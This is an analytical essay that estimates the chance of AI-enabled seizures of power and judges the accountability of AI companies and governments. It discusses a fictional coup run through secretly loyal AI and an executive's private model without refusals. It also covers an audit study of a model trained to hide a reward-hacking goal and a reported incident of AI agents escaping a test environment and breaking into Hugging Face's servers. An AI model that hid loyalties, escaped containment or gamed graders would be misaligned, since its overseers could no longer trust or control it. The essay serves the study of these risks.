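The AI Futures Project's scenario combines a secret loyalty with exclusive access. By mid-2027, AI does most of the research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive expects the government to push him aside once officials understand what the company has. He has private access to a version of the AI that never refuses a request, and a few compliant employees grant him the other permissions he needs. OpenBrain's next models are secretly loyal to him.

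The president then sets up a committee to oversee the company, but its members rely on advice from the company's AI. The government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power, partly on that advice. The rivals' CEOs demand an audit, which finds nothing, and officials dismiss the CEOs' suspicions as envy. The army adopts weapons that the AI helped to design. An ally of the executive wins the 2028 election, and within a few years foreign governments negotiate with the executive first, and their meetings with the president are ceremonial.

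The story rests on four assumptions:

- Alignment works, so the AI has the goals its developers give it.
- Loyalties are hard to detect.
- One company is far ahead of the others.
- The head of that company wants power and is willing to take it.

If alignment does not work, s falls, but the future may be no safer, because the AI could take power for itself, which the formula includes in H. The overall danger falls only if unreliable alignment makes executives afraid to try to seize control.

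If auditors can detect the AI's loyalties, they might expose the plot before the army depends on the AI. The risk of exposure could also deter an executive from trying. But someone outside the executive's control has to run the tests early. In the scenario, the audit comes after the AI has become much more capable than anything the auditors have.

If OpenBrain's lead were smaller, its rivals would have AI good enough to examine OpenBrain's, and customers and officials could get a second opinion. More company heads might be tempted to seize control, but each would face stronger opposition. A government can unintentionally remove the protection that rivals provide, as it does in the story when it merges the projects.

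A company head who does not want power will not start this plot, but a successor, a group of senior staff or an official with the right access might still start one. Motives can also change with opportunity. The fictional executive creates the loyalty first and decides later whether to use it. Forethought thinks many potential plotters are opportunists of this kind, who would act only if an easy chance came up. If so, safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined plotter could get round them.

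Multiplying the probabilities of the four assumptions gives a rough probability for this scenario, provided that each is estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment works, a 50 per cent chance that the loyalties escape detection, a 20 per cent chance that one company gains a commanding lead, and a 25 per cent chance that its head tries to take over. The product is 2 per cent, the bottom of the range of guesses that AI Futures Project published. Probabilities of 90, 80, 50 and 55 per cent, for example, would give about 20 per cent, the top of the range. Both calculations assume that the company's head always succeeds if all four assumptions hold.

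The formula's branch for a single company already assumes a commanding lead, so an estimator working on that branch should leave the probability of that lead out of the product. This raises the lower figure from 2 to 10 per cent.

### What the sceptics say

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a corporate plot would need too many willing accomplices. He compares it to the head of a hospital getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. This is possible, but the doctors would have to agree and keep quiet, and some would not.

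This is a strong argument against a plot in a company that still depends on human researchers. It is weaker once the research is done by AI that obeys whoever runs the company. By late 2026 the leading companies had automated only part of their research, and their staff could still notice what was going on. Even in the scenario, which assumes far more automation, the executive needs a few employees to grant him access. A company could therefore preserve much of Alexander's protection by requiring several people's consent for such access, even if they had little other work left to do.

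Other critics doubt the political half of the scenario, in which the AI improves the executive's speeches, quietly hinders his rivals and tilts social media in his favour. One argues that nudges too small to notice could hardly multiply anyone's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten. If a chief executive's odds started at 1 to 10,000, they would still be only 1 to 1,000 after a tenfold increase. The same critic doubts that TikTok could ever have put a candidate friendly to China in power, even though it influences what millions of people watch. Another critic sees little evidence that the ability to sway large groups carries over to getting a particular person to do a particular thing.

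The scenario's defenders answer that the AI does much more than run a social network. It advises nearly everyone influential, knows what each of them wants and can coordinate millions of copies of itself. They add that the executive is already famous and powerful before the plot begins. The first critic accepts part of this and would give the plot better than even odds if the AI were vastly better than any human at politics and secretly loyal.

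That concession shows that most of the danger comes from secret loyalties. Without them, other people's AI advisers would work for those people, and the executive would be just one of many ambitious people. Influence alone should therefore add little to sᵢ unless one side has much better AI than everyone else.

### Slower ways to lose control

A small group could also end up in control without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes a company or country that becomes so rich that existing institutions can no longer make it do anything. It might start with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, earn trillions of dollars a year and invest the money in further growth. If it grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would own nearly everything.

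How long that would take depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose a company starts with 1 per cent of the world's output, which is more than any company has now. If its output grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the world's stayed flat, it would have half of the world's output after about eleven years and 99 per cent after about twenty-three. If its output doubled every year, it would reach those shares after about seven and thirteen years.

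Governments would have all that time to tax, regulate or break up the company, and competitors would have time to copy its technology. The profile calls this route speculative. For an estimate that covers only ten years, wealth probably matters more for how it helps other routes, because it buys political influence and factories. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds a huge robot workforce for ordinary business. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make weapons.

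Damage to people's ability to see what is happening is harder to measure. Companies and governments may keep their most capable AI secret, for good reasons or bad. Events may move too fast to follow without the best AI, which only a few people have. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended it. A company could lobby each legislator with arguments and offers of help designed for that person. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of damage the least studied of the dangers it describes and doubts that it would concentrate power by itself.

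It could still make every other route easier. The public's chances to discover and stop a government plot, which reassure Alexander, are much less useful if people get their news and advice from AI that the plotters control.

These slower routes belong in sᵢ if a few people have gained effective control by the date of judgement, even if nobody can say exactly when it happened. An estimator can validly count them in tᵢ instead, as failures of the original holder, but including them in both would count the same risk twice.

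### How far the safeguards exist

Researchers have shown that they can train AI to hide its aims, so the value of audits depends on how often auditors find those aims. The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, including by exploiting the graders' known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

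The result supports Forethought's demand that auditors get full access, but it does not show that such audits are reliable. Three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a method that misses as many as 63 per cent of hidden goals. The model was also much less capable than the ones that would make a coup possible, and its hidden goal was not loyalty to a person. In addition, nobody at the company had a reason to obstruct the audit, as an executive plotting a coup would.

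According to Forethought, military AI in April 2025 was designed only to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for using it legally. This is tolerable while the operators can refuse illegal orders, but it becomes dangerous if armies remove them without redesigning the AI.

Developers have made more progress on written rules. Anthropic's constitution prohibits its Claude models from helping with the most extreme seizures of power, and no instruction or argument is supposed to override this prohibition. In less obvious cases, Claude has to judge whether somebody is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether that power remains subject to real checks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

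Like any trained refusal, these rules protect least against the company's own leaders. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. The fictional executive at OpenBrain starts with such an exception, a private version of the AI without the usual refusals. To judge a company's rules, it would therefore be most useful to know whether they apply to the models its leaders use, and whether an outsider has checked.

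Some safeguards also move the risk from one group to another. 80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for a government official. Anyone who lowers s for companies because of a new law should check whether the same law raises s for governments.

### From the evidence to a value for s

Suppose again that the estimator starts from AI that can do all the work of AI research and judges the result ten years later. For a government-led project, the historical figure for a country like the United States is at most about 1.4 per cent. That figure assumes that soldiers and officials can still refuse. If AI removed most of their power to refuse, the country might become as exposed to coups as the military governments in Zhu's data. At their rate of 8.3 successful coups per 100 country-years, the chance of at least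 one in ten years is 58 per cent.

If an estimator gives a one in three chance that the government's safeguards fail that badly, the estimate is ⅓ × 58 + ⅔ × 1.4, or about 20 per cent. The comparison is crude. Military governments have so many coups because many officers have troops and distrust one another, whereas only one or two people might be able to turn an automated army against the state. Still, it gives the estimator a figure based on real cases that can be questioned and revised.

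If several rivals have AI of similar quality, a plotter in one organisation would have to overcome the others. Suppose three companies each have a 5 per cent chance that a few insiders take over. The chance of a takeover in at least one is 14 per cent, but the other two companies could still resist, so most of those takeovers would not give anyone control of AI as a whole. Lowering the chance of a severe failure from one in three to one in nine gives an sᵢ of about 8 per cent.

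Coup statistics are of little use for estimating the risk from a single dominant company. The four-assumption calculation gave a 10 per cent chance that a lone chief executive would seize control using a secretly loyal AI, assuming the company already had a lead. Doubling this to 20 per cent allows for groups of insiders and for the two routes that need no secret loyalty. This estimate assumes that somebody can still restrain the head of the company. If nobody can, the risk should be counted in tᵢ instead.

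| Holder at the starting point | Share if humans keep control | sᵢ over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 10% | 20% |
| One government-led project | 13% | 20% |
| Several rivals in balance | 77% | 8% |

The overall chance of a seizure, weighted by the shares from the previous section, is about 11 per cent. This is slightly below the 12 to 18 per cent implied by Davidson's guess for the United States over thirty years.

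The figure for a government-led project depends almost entirely on the chance that its safeguards fail. If a country bought its military AI from several suppliers, gave independent auditors full access and divided command over autonomous weapons, an estimator might lower that chance to one in ten, and sᵢ would fall to about 7 per cent. If a president had already put AI that obeyed him personally into the army, an estimator might raise the chance to two in three, and sᵢ would rise to about 39 per cent.

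## Judging whether AI companies can be trusted with control

Suppose one company holds the most capable AI and nobody seizes control of it. The company may still turn out badly, and tᵢ is the probability that it does not. By the middle standard, a company has not turned out badly if, after ten years, the people its AI affects can still find out what the company is doing and correct it.

A company can remain correctable because its leaders choose to, or because somebody makes them. In symbols:

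t = w + (1 − w) × d × r

Here w is the probability that the leaders willingly stay open to correction even when it costs them a lot. If they don't, d is the probability that other people notice, and r is the probability that those people can then make the company change course. Four checks supply the evidence:

- **Removal:** who can dismiss the company's head? This informs r.
- **Commitments:** which promises has the company kept when keeping them was expensive? This informs w.
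- **Verification:** what can outsiders confirm for themselves? This informs d.
- **Dissent:** can staff object without losing their jobs? This also informs d, because employees often learn of a problem first.

A board that removes a reckless chief executive does not by itself satisfy the middle standard, because most of the people affected had no say in choosing the board. So r should count courts and elected governments, but boards only as far as they act for the public.

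All the evidence comes from companies that still need customers, investors and staff. A company far ahead of its rivals would need them less, so the checks that work today might stop working.

### Who can remove the head

OpenAI has had a nonprofit at the top since its founding. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. One of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. But almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

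OpenAI's board also had the legal power to remove Altman, and used it in November 2023. Four of the six directors dismissed him, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. One of the four was Sutskever, who had put his doubts about Altman in writing six years earlier. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had endangered. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that his conduct had not required it.

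The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 showed that a legal power to remove a chief executive has little effect if the staff and the main investor side with him. Elon Musk had argued in 2017 that the ability to leave was his colleagues' greatest power. It was the staff's greatest power in 2023, but they used it to protect Altman from the board. This is only one case, though, and the board might have kept more of the staff's support if it had explained itself on the first day.

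Automation could strengthen or weaken a board's power to dismiss a chief executive. If AI did most of the research, a mass resignation would do less damage, so a board could more easily dismiss a popular chief executive. But the dismissal would take effect only if the AI and whoever ran the datacentres obeyed the board. An executive who alone could instruct the AI might ignore the board.

Anthropic lets outsiders choose most of its board. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic filed plans in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and under its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust keeps its power to choose a majority of the board after the listing. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026),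 the trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of that general vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. The special shares held by Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, carry no general vote.

On paper, the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees, who have no stake in the company, could dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that one of those four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, and the chief executive had the power to break ties. If that power extended to a vote on his own dismissal, he could have blocked it until the trust filled its seat.

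The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from investors but means nobody outside the trust can correct them. They must notify the board's nominating committee of an appointment, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. Although it can replace the directors who oversee the company, it cannot order anyone to stop a training run.

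Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the company's trust if they act together. Founders and employees acting together also defeated OpenAI's board, but at Anthropic they have a legal route. Outsiders also cannot read the trust's full terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions under provisions the company had not disclosed.

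Anthropic's trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz sees them as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may matter less than it seems for the question of who controls AI, because people who have run public institutions may recognise an abuse of power sooner than a machine learning researcher would.

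The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the group that holds it. KSL reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board in a single year. This would slow down both a hostile buyer and shareholders with a legitimate complaint. The trust's share has no expiry date.

Being a public benefit corporation adds little to the case for trusting an AI company with control. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not the public, sue directors for failing to balance the company's public purpose against profit.

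Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, holds shares with ten votes each, which give him about 60 per cent of the votes for well under a fifth of the equity, so he cannot be removed without his own consent. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, also holds a large majority of its votes, and in February 2026 he merged his AI company, xAI, into it. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. Nobody inside either company can restrain its head, so r depends entirely on courts and governments, and w depends largely on that person.

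Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose management can replace DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. Hassabis is the easiest of the five heads to remove, but the people who could remove him answer to shareholders rather than the public.

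### Promises that cost something

A company's promise is weak evidence of its character until keeping it hurts the business. The best-known promise is Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company not to train or release models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards, and to pause if necessary. In May 2025, Anthropic followed the policy by putting stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Adding these protections took work, but Anthropic did not lose its place among the leading AI companies as a result.

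On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

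*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay, treats this as the last of several retreats. The policy's second version, in October 2024, replaced numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. In response, SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later cut it again to 1.7. The essay stresses that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each retreat than at the one before, and that the last came in the same month the company raised $30 billion. It also notes that the policy had, from the start, contained an escape clause that most readers forgot.

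The point about valuations is weak because Anthropic's value was rising almost continuously, so a change on nearly any date would have come at a higher valuation. The timing relative to the technology is more damaging. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, less than five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, so the promise might have been about to constrain the company.

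That same week, Anthropic also kept an expensive commitment. The US Department of Defense demanded that the company drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the tools a government would want for a coup, so the refusal is directly relevant to who ends up in control of advanced AI.

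Anthropic kept a limit on what its customers may do with AI but abandoned a limit on its own progress. How a company handles limits on itself is better evidence of how it would treat its own power. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason for abandoning the limit, and that reason would not apply to a company far ahead of everyone else. An estimator who believes the stated reason should therefore treat the lapse as weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave as a sole leader.

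Other companies have also broken promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team within a year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, although it had promised governments more openness. xAI missed its own deadline for finishing a safety policy. Keeping any of these promises would have required a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause.

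### What outsiders can verify

AI companies now give some outsiders access to internal information, but the companies decide who gets it and what those people may publish. Because of Anthropic's redactions, for example, only METR has seen much of the evidence for its finding that research at the company has sped up, so everyone else has to trust METR. That is still much better than trusting the company alone, and METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions.

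In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an outside group, to examine this embarrassing failure. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that METR investigated and released a detailed account in late August. An outsider could thus examine one of the worst incidents of the year within weeks. But the break-in was hard to keep quiet because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Outsiders would be less likely to learn that an executive had a private version of a model without its usual refusals, since that would have no such victim.

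Some redactions should worry an estimator more than others. A company has good reasons to hide a technique that would help its rivals or a flaw that would help a hacker, but no comparable reason to hide who may change a model's training or whether senior executives need a second person's approval. An estimator would learn more about control from a report that covered those questions than from another measurement of what the models can do.

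Independent ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, cover more companies in less depth. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans. The overall score is the average of their grades, on a scale where 4 is an A.

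| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

No company scored above a D on existential safety, the Index's category for plans to control advanced AI. The grades predate Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026.

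The Index raised Anthropic's grade from a C in December 2024 to a C+ a year later, while SaferAI lowered the company's score over the same period. These changes are compatible because the two ratings cover different things. SaferAI rates how rigorously a company manages risk, and the vaguer thresholds hurt Anthropic on that measure, while the Index also rewards research and openness. Neither score measures t, since a company could have excellent tests for biological weapons and a chief executive whom nobody can remove. The ratings are more useful for comparing companies, and the gap between the top three and the rest is large enough to take seriously.

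### Whether staff can object safely

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI initially said an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, but OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

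The researchers replied on 9 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

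Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI could be right that they broke a rule, since a company that holds dangerous information needs rules about who may share it. But the rule could also be so broad that ordinary work with an evaluator breaks it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) points out that the case has exposed a disagreement about how staff may work with outside evaluators.

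For an estimate of d, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. An employee who notices something odd in a model's training now has to wonder whether they are obliged to tell METR or could be fired for it. Evaluators get much of their information from such employees, so outside verification also weakens if staff become less candid. OpenAI could undo some of this harm by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone independent review the three cases.

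OpenAI's earlier record is mixed. Until May 2024 it asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In July 2025 it was the only company in the AI Safety Index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. But a company with a good written policy can still have staff who are afraid to speak up, and outsiders can see the policy much more easily than the fear.

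### The statement against Anthropic

The most public attack on an AI company's trustworthiness is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. It also accuses the company of using safety as a brand, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

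The Center for AI Safety led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They included the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, highlighted two signatories from the industry: Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, whose institute wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, also signed.

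Verdon and Soares agree more about Anthropic's honesty than about what it should do, since they would give it opposite advice. Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. These interests don't make the charges false, and readers can check the main ones. Anthropic did weaken its pledges and is trying to build AI that improves AI. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the change in February, which Anthropic announced and explained. It fits the vaguer thresholds of 2024 better, because few people outside the field noticed them.

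Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute whose index ranked Anthropic first, also signed the statement. That ranking is compatible with the statement's conclusion, because Anthropic's grade was a C+ and the safest of eight companies can still be unsafe.

Anthropic had answered the central charge ten months earlier, in the constitution it wrote for Claude. It called its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It also conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

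### Whether a careful company at the front improves the odds

One argument is that Anthropic should be compared with the company that would take its place. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its staff and customers would go to its rivals, and the rival that took the lead might have a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss. A careful company can also do safety research that requires the most capable models, and show that a precaution is affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar policies within about a year of Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy.

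Suppose t is 50 per cent for a careful company and 20 per cent for the others, and that competing gives the careful company a one in three chance of being the leader if a single company gets far ahead. The average t for a lone company then rises by 10 points. In the earlier estimates, a lone company led in 10 per cent of the futures in which humans keep control, the chance of a seizure was 20 per cent, and H was about 71 per cent. The direct gain in P through t is therefore 0.71 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 10, or about 0.6 of a percentage point.

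An extra competitor might also make everyone hurry, which would lower H. If P is 40 per cent when humans keep control, each one-point fall in H lowers P by 0.4 of a point, so a fall of only one and a half points would cancel the gain of 0.6 of a point. The case for having a careful company at the front therefore depends less on its chance of winning than on its effects on others, such as discovering how to align AI or persuading governments to slow the race. Those effects could be far larger than 0.6 of a point, but they are much harder to measure.

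Opponents reply that competition leaves companies little room to act on good intentions. A company that slows down loses customers and researchers to those that do not, and can then afford less computing power. The companies left at the front are the ones that did not slow down, whatever their founders wanted. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause fit this account closely, as does its securities filing. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow down unless the industry does.

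The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who want higher profits, but the company still has to pay its bills. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. A company with those obligations has to keep selling more AI even if its whole board would prefer to wait.

This argument is strongest while rivals are close. If one company gets far ahead, it has room to slow down, and its leaders' intentions start to matter a great deal. But by then the race may have shaped their character. Leaders who have spent a decade explaining why each precaution could wait may find it hard to stop. They may also sincerely believe that only they can be trusted with the lead, which would make them reluctant to give anyone else the power to correct them.

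### From one record to 20 and 50 per cent

Two fair-minded assessors could accept every fact above and still disagree about Anthropic's value of t. Suppose both put d at 50 per cent, because evaluators have had real access and published unwelcome findings, but only by invitation and with redactions.

The pessimist sets w at 10 per cent. In her view, the promise to pause was the one commitment that would have limited Anthropic's power, and the company dropped it just as it was about to matter. She expects the company to find a new reason whenever accountability becomes burdensome. She sets r at 20 per cent because the founders and employees can overrule the trust, the trust's terms are not public, and OpenAI's board failed in 2023 despite having clear legal authority. A company far ahead in AI would also have better lawyers and lobbyists than any government trying to restrain it. Her t is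 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.19, or about 20 per cent.

The optimist sets w at 35 per cent. He gives more weight to the refusal to the Department of Defense, which lost Anthropic its largest potential customer, and to the co-founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares. He accepts that competition was the true reason for dropping the pause, and notes that a sole leader would not face competition. He sets r at 45 per cent because people without a financial stake choose most of the board, and because the US government can still intervene. His t is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50.

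| | w | d | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Optimist | 35% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Pessimist with the optimist's w | 35% | 50% | 20% | 42% |
| Pessimist with the optimist's r | 10% | 50% | 45% | 30% |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the disagreement about the leaders' character (w). If the pessimist adopted the optimist's view of it and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise to 42 per cent. Adopting only his view of the trust and the government (r) would raise it to 30 per cent. Publishing the trust agreement could narrow their disagreement about r within a day, but their disagreement about w would probably last until Anthropic was clearly in the lead and had to decide whether to slow down.

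## Judging whether governments can be trusted with control

The formula for companies, t = w + (1 − w) × d × r, also works for a government that holds the most capable AI. As before, w is about the leaders' willingness to accept correction, d about whether other people notice a problem, and r about whether those people can force a change. The evidence comes from four checks:

- **Constraints on the executive:** can courts, legislators and voters stop the head of government? This informs r.
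- **Visibility:** can courts and legislators find out how the government uses AI, and understand what they find? This informs d.
- **Law:** what must developers do, and what must the state itself do? This informs both d and r.
- **Acceptance abroad:** could other countries live with the arrangement? Most of the people whom the AI affects live in them.

A leader's character is harder to use as evidence about a government than about a company. A founder may run a company for decades, but an American president leaves after eight years at most. Over a ten-year period, w therefore depends partly on people nobody can name yet.

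### Constraints on the executive

The most detailed measure of these constraints comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal part covers checks on the executive by the legislature and courts, equality before the law, and civil liberties. Experts on each country, typically five or more per question, score most of the underlying indicators independently.

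Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these scores for the end of 2025:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Rank among 179 countries | 51st | 171st |
| Electoral part | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Liberal part | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The American score was 0.75 a year earlier. According to V-Dem, only 36 of the 25,464 scores it has calculated for the years since 1789 involved a bigger one-year fall. The new score has a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, which would put the country anywhere from about 42nd to 63rd. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the fall.

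The separate scores for Congress and the courts are more useful for estimating r than the total. The score for legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. On this evidence, judges seem more likely than Congress to resist a president. V-Dem rescores elections only in election years, so its 2025 election scores still describe the 2024 election.

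Part of the fall in Congress's score may be easy to reverse. A Congress run by the president's own party can decline to investigate him without losing the legal power to do so, and a Congress run by his opponents could use that power within months. Lost expertise and dismissed officials would take longer to replace.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the report in a commentary printed with it. They object to inflated language and to global averages that a few populous countries dominate, and they point out that 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in 2025. But they do not dispute the American figures, which they call "the big story".

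China scores low in almost every respect. No court, legislature or electorate can overrule the leadership of the Communist Party, so correction would have to come from inside the party. The index is good evidence about the middle standard, which requires accountability. It does not measure competence or kindness, and it is much weaker evidence about whether a government would commit atrocities with AI.

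### What forecasters expect for American democracy

*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026) reports that Metaculus's forecast of the chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030 fell from 25 per cent in October 2025 to 17 per cent by 5 March 2026. The passage of time explains some of the fall. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, five months in which democracy survived would lower the forecast from 25 per cent to about 23.

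The forecast covers only whether The Economist will stop classifying the country as a democracy. The magazine's sister company, the Economist Intelligence Unit, scores countries out of 10 and counts those above 6 as full or flawed democracies. A small prediction market on a similar question, *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States*, resolves yes only if the unit calls the country a hybrid or authoritarian regime. It stood at 18 per cent in October 2025. A president could hide the government's use of AI from Congress for years without lowering the country's score to 6 or below.

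The answer can differ greatly between organisations' labels. In January 2025, 66 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* gave an 82 per cent chance that the country would remain one until 2030. V-Dem no longer classed the US as a liberal democracy in its scores for 2025, published in March 2026. According to the Pew Research Center, V-Dem looks at elections, checks and balances and civil rights, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also rates political participation and culture.

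Prediction markets that use money tend to overprice unlikely events in the distant future. Suppose an event trades at 5 per cent and a trader thinks its real chance is 1 per cent. A commenter on *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* explains that to bet against it, the trader must lock up 95 cents for years to win 5 cents, and could earn more from a savings account. Metaculus avoids this problem because it doesn't use money.

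*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* concludes that expert opinion should take priority over markets on long-range questions. It notes that several forecasts barely moved in five months, but this is weak evidence against them, since forecasters who had already expected the events of those months had no reason to change their forecasts.

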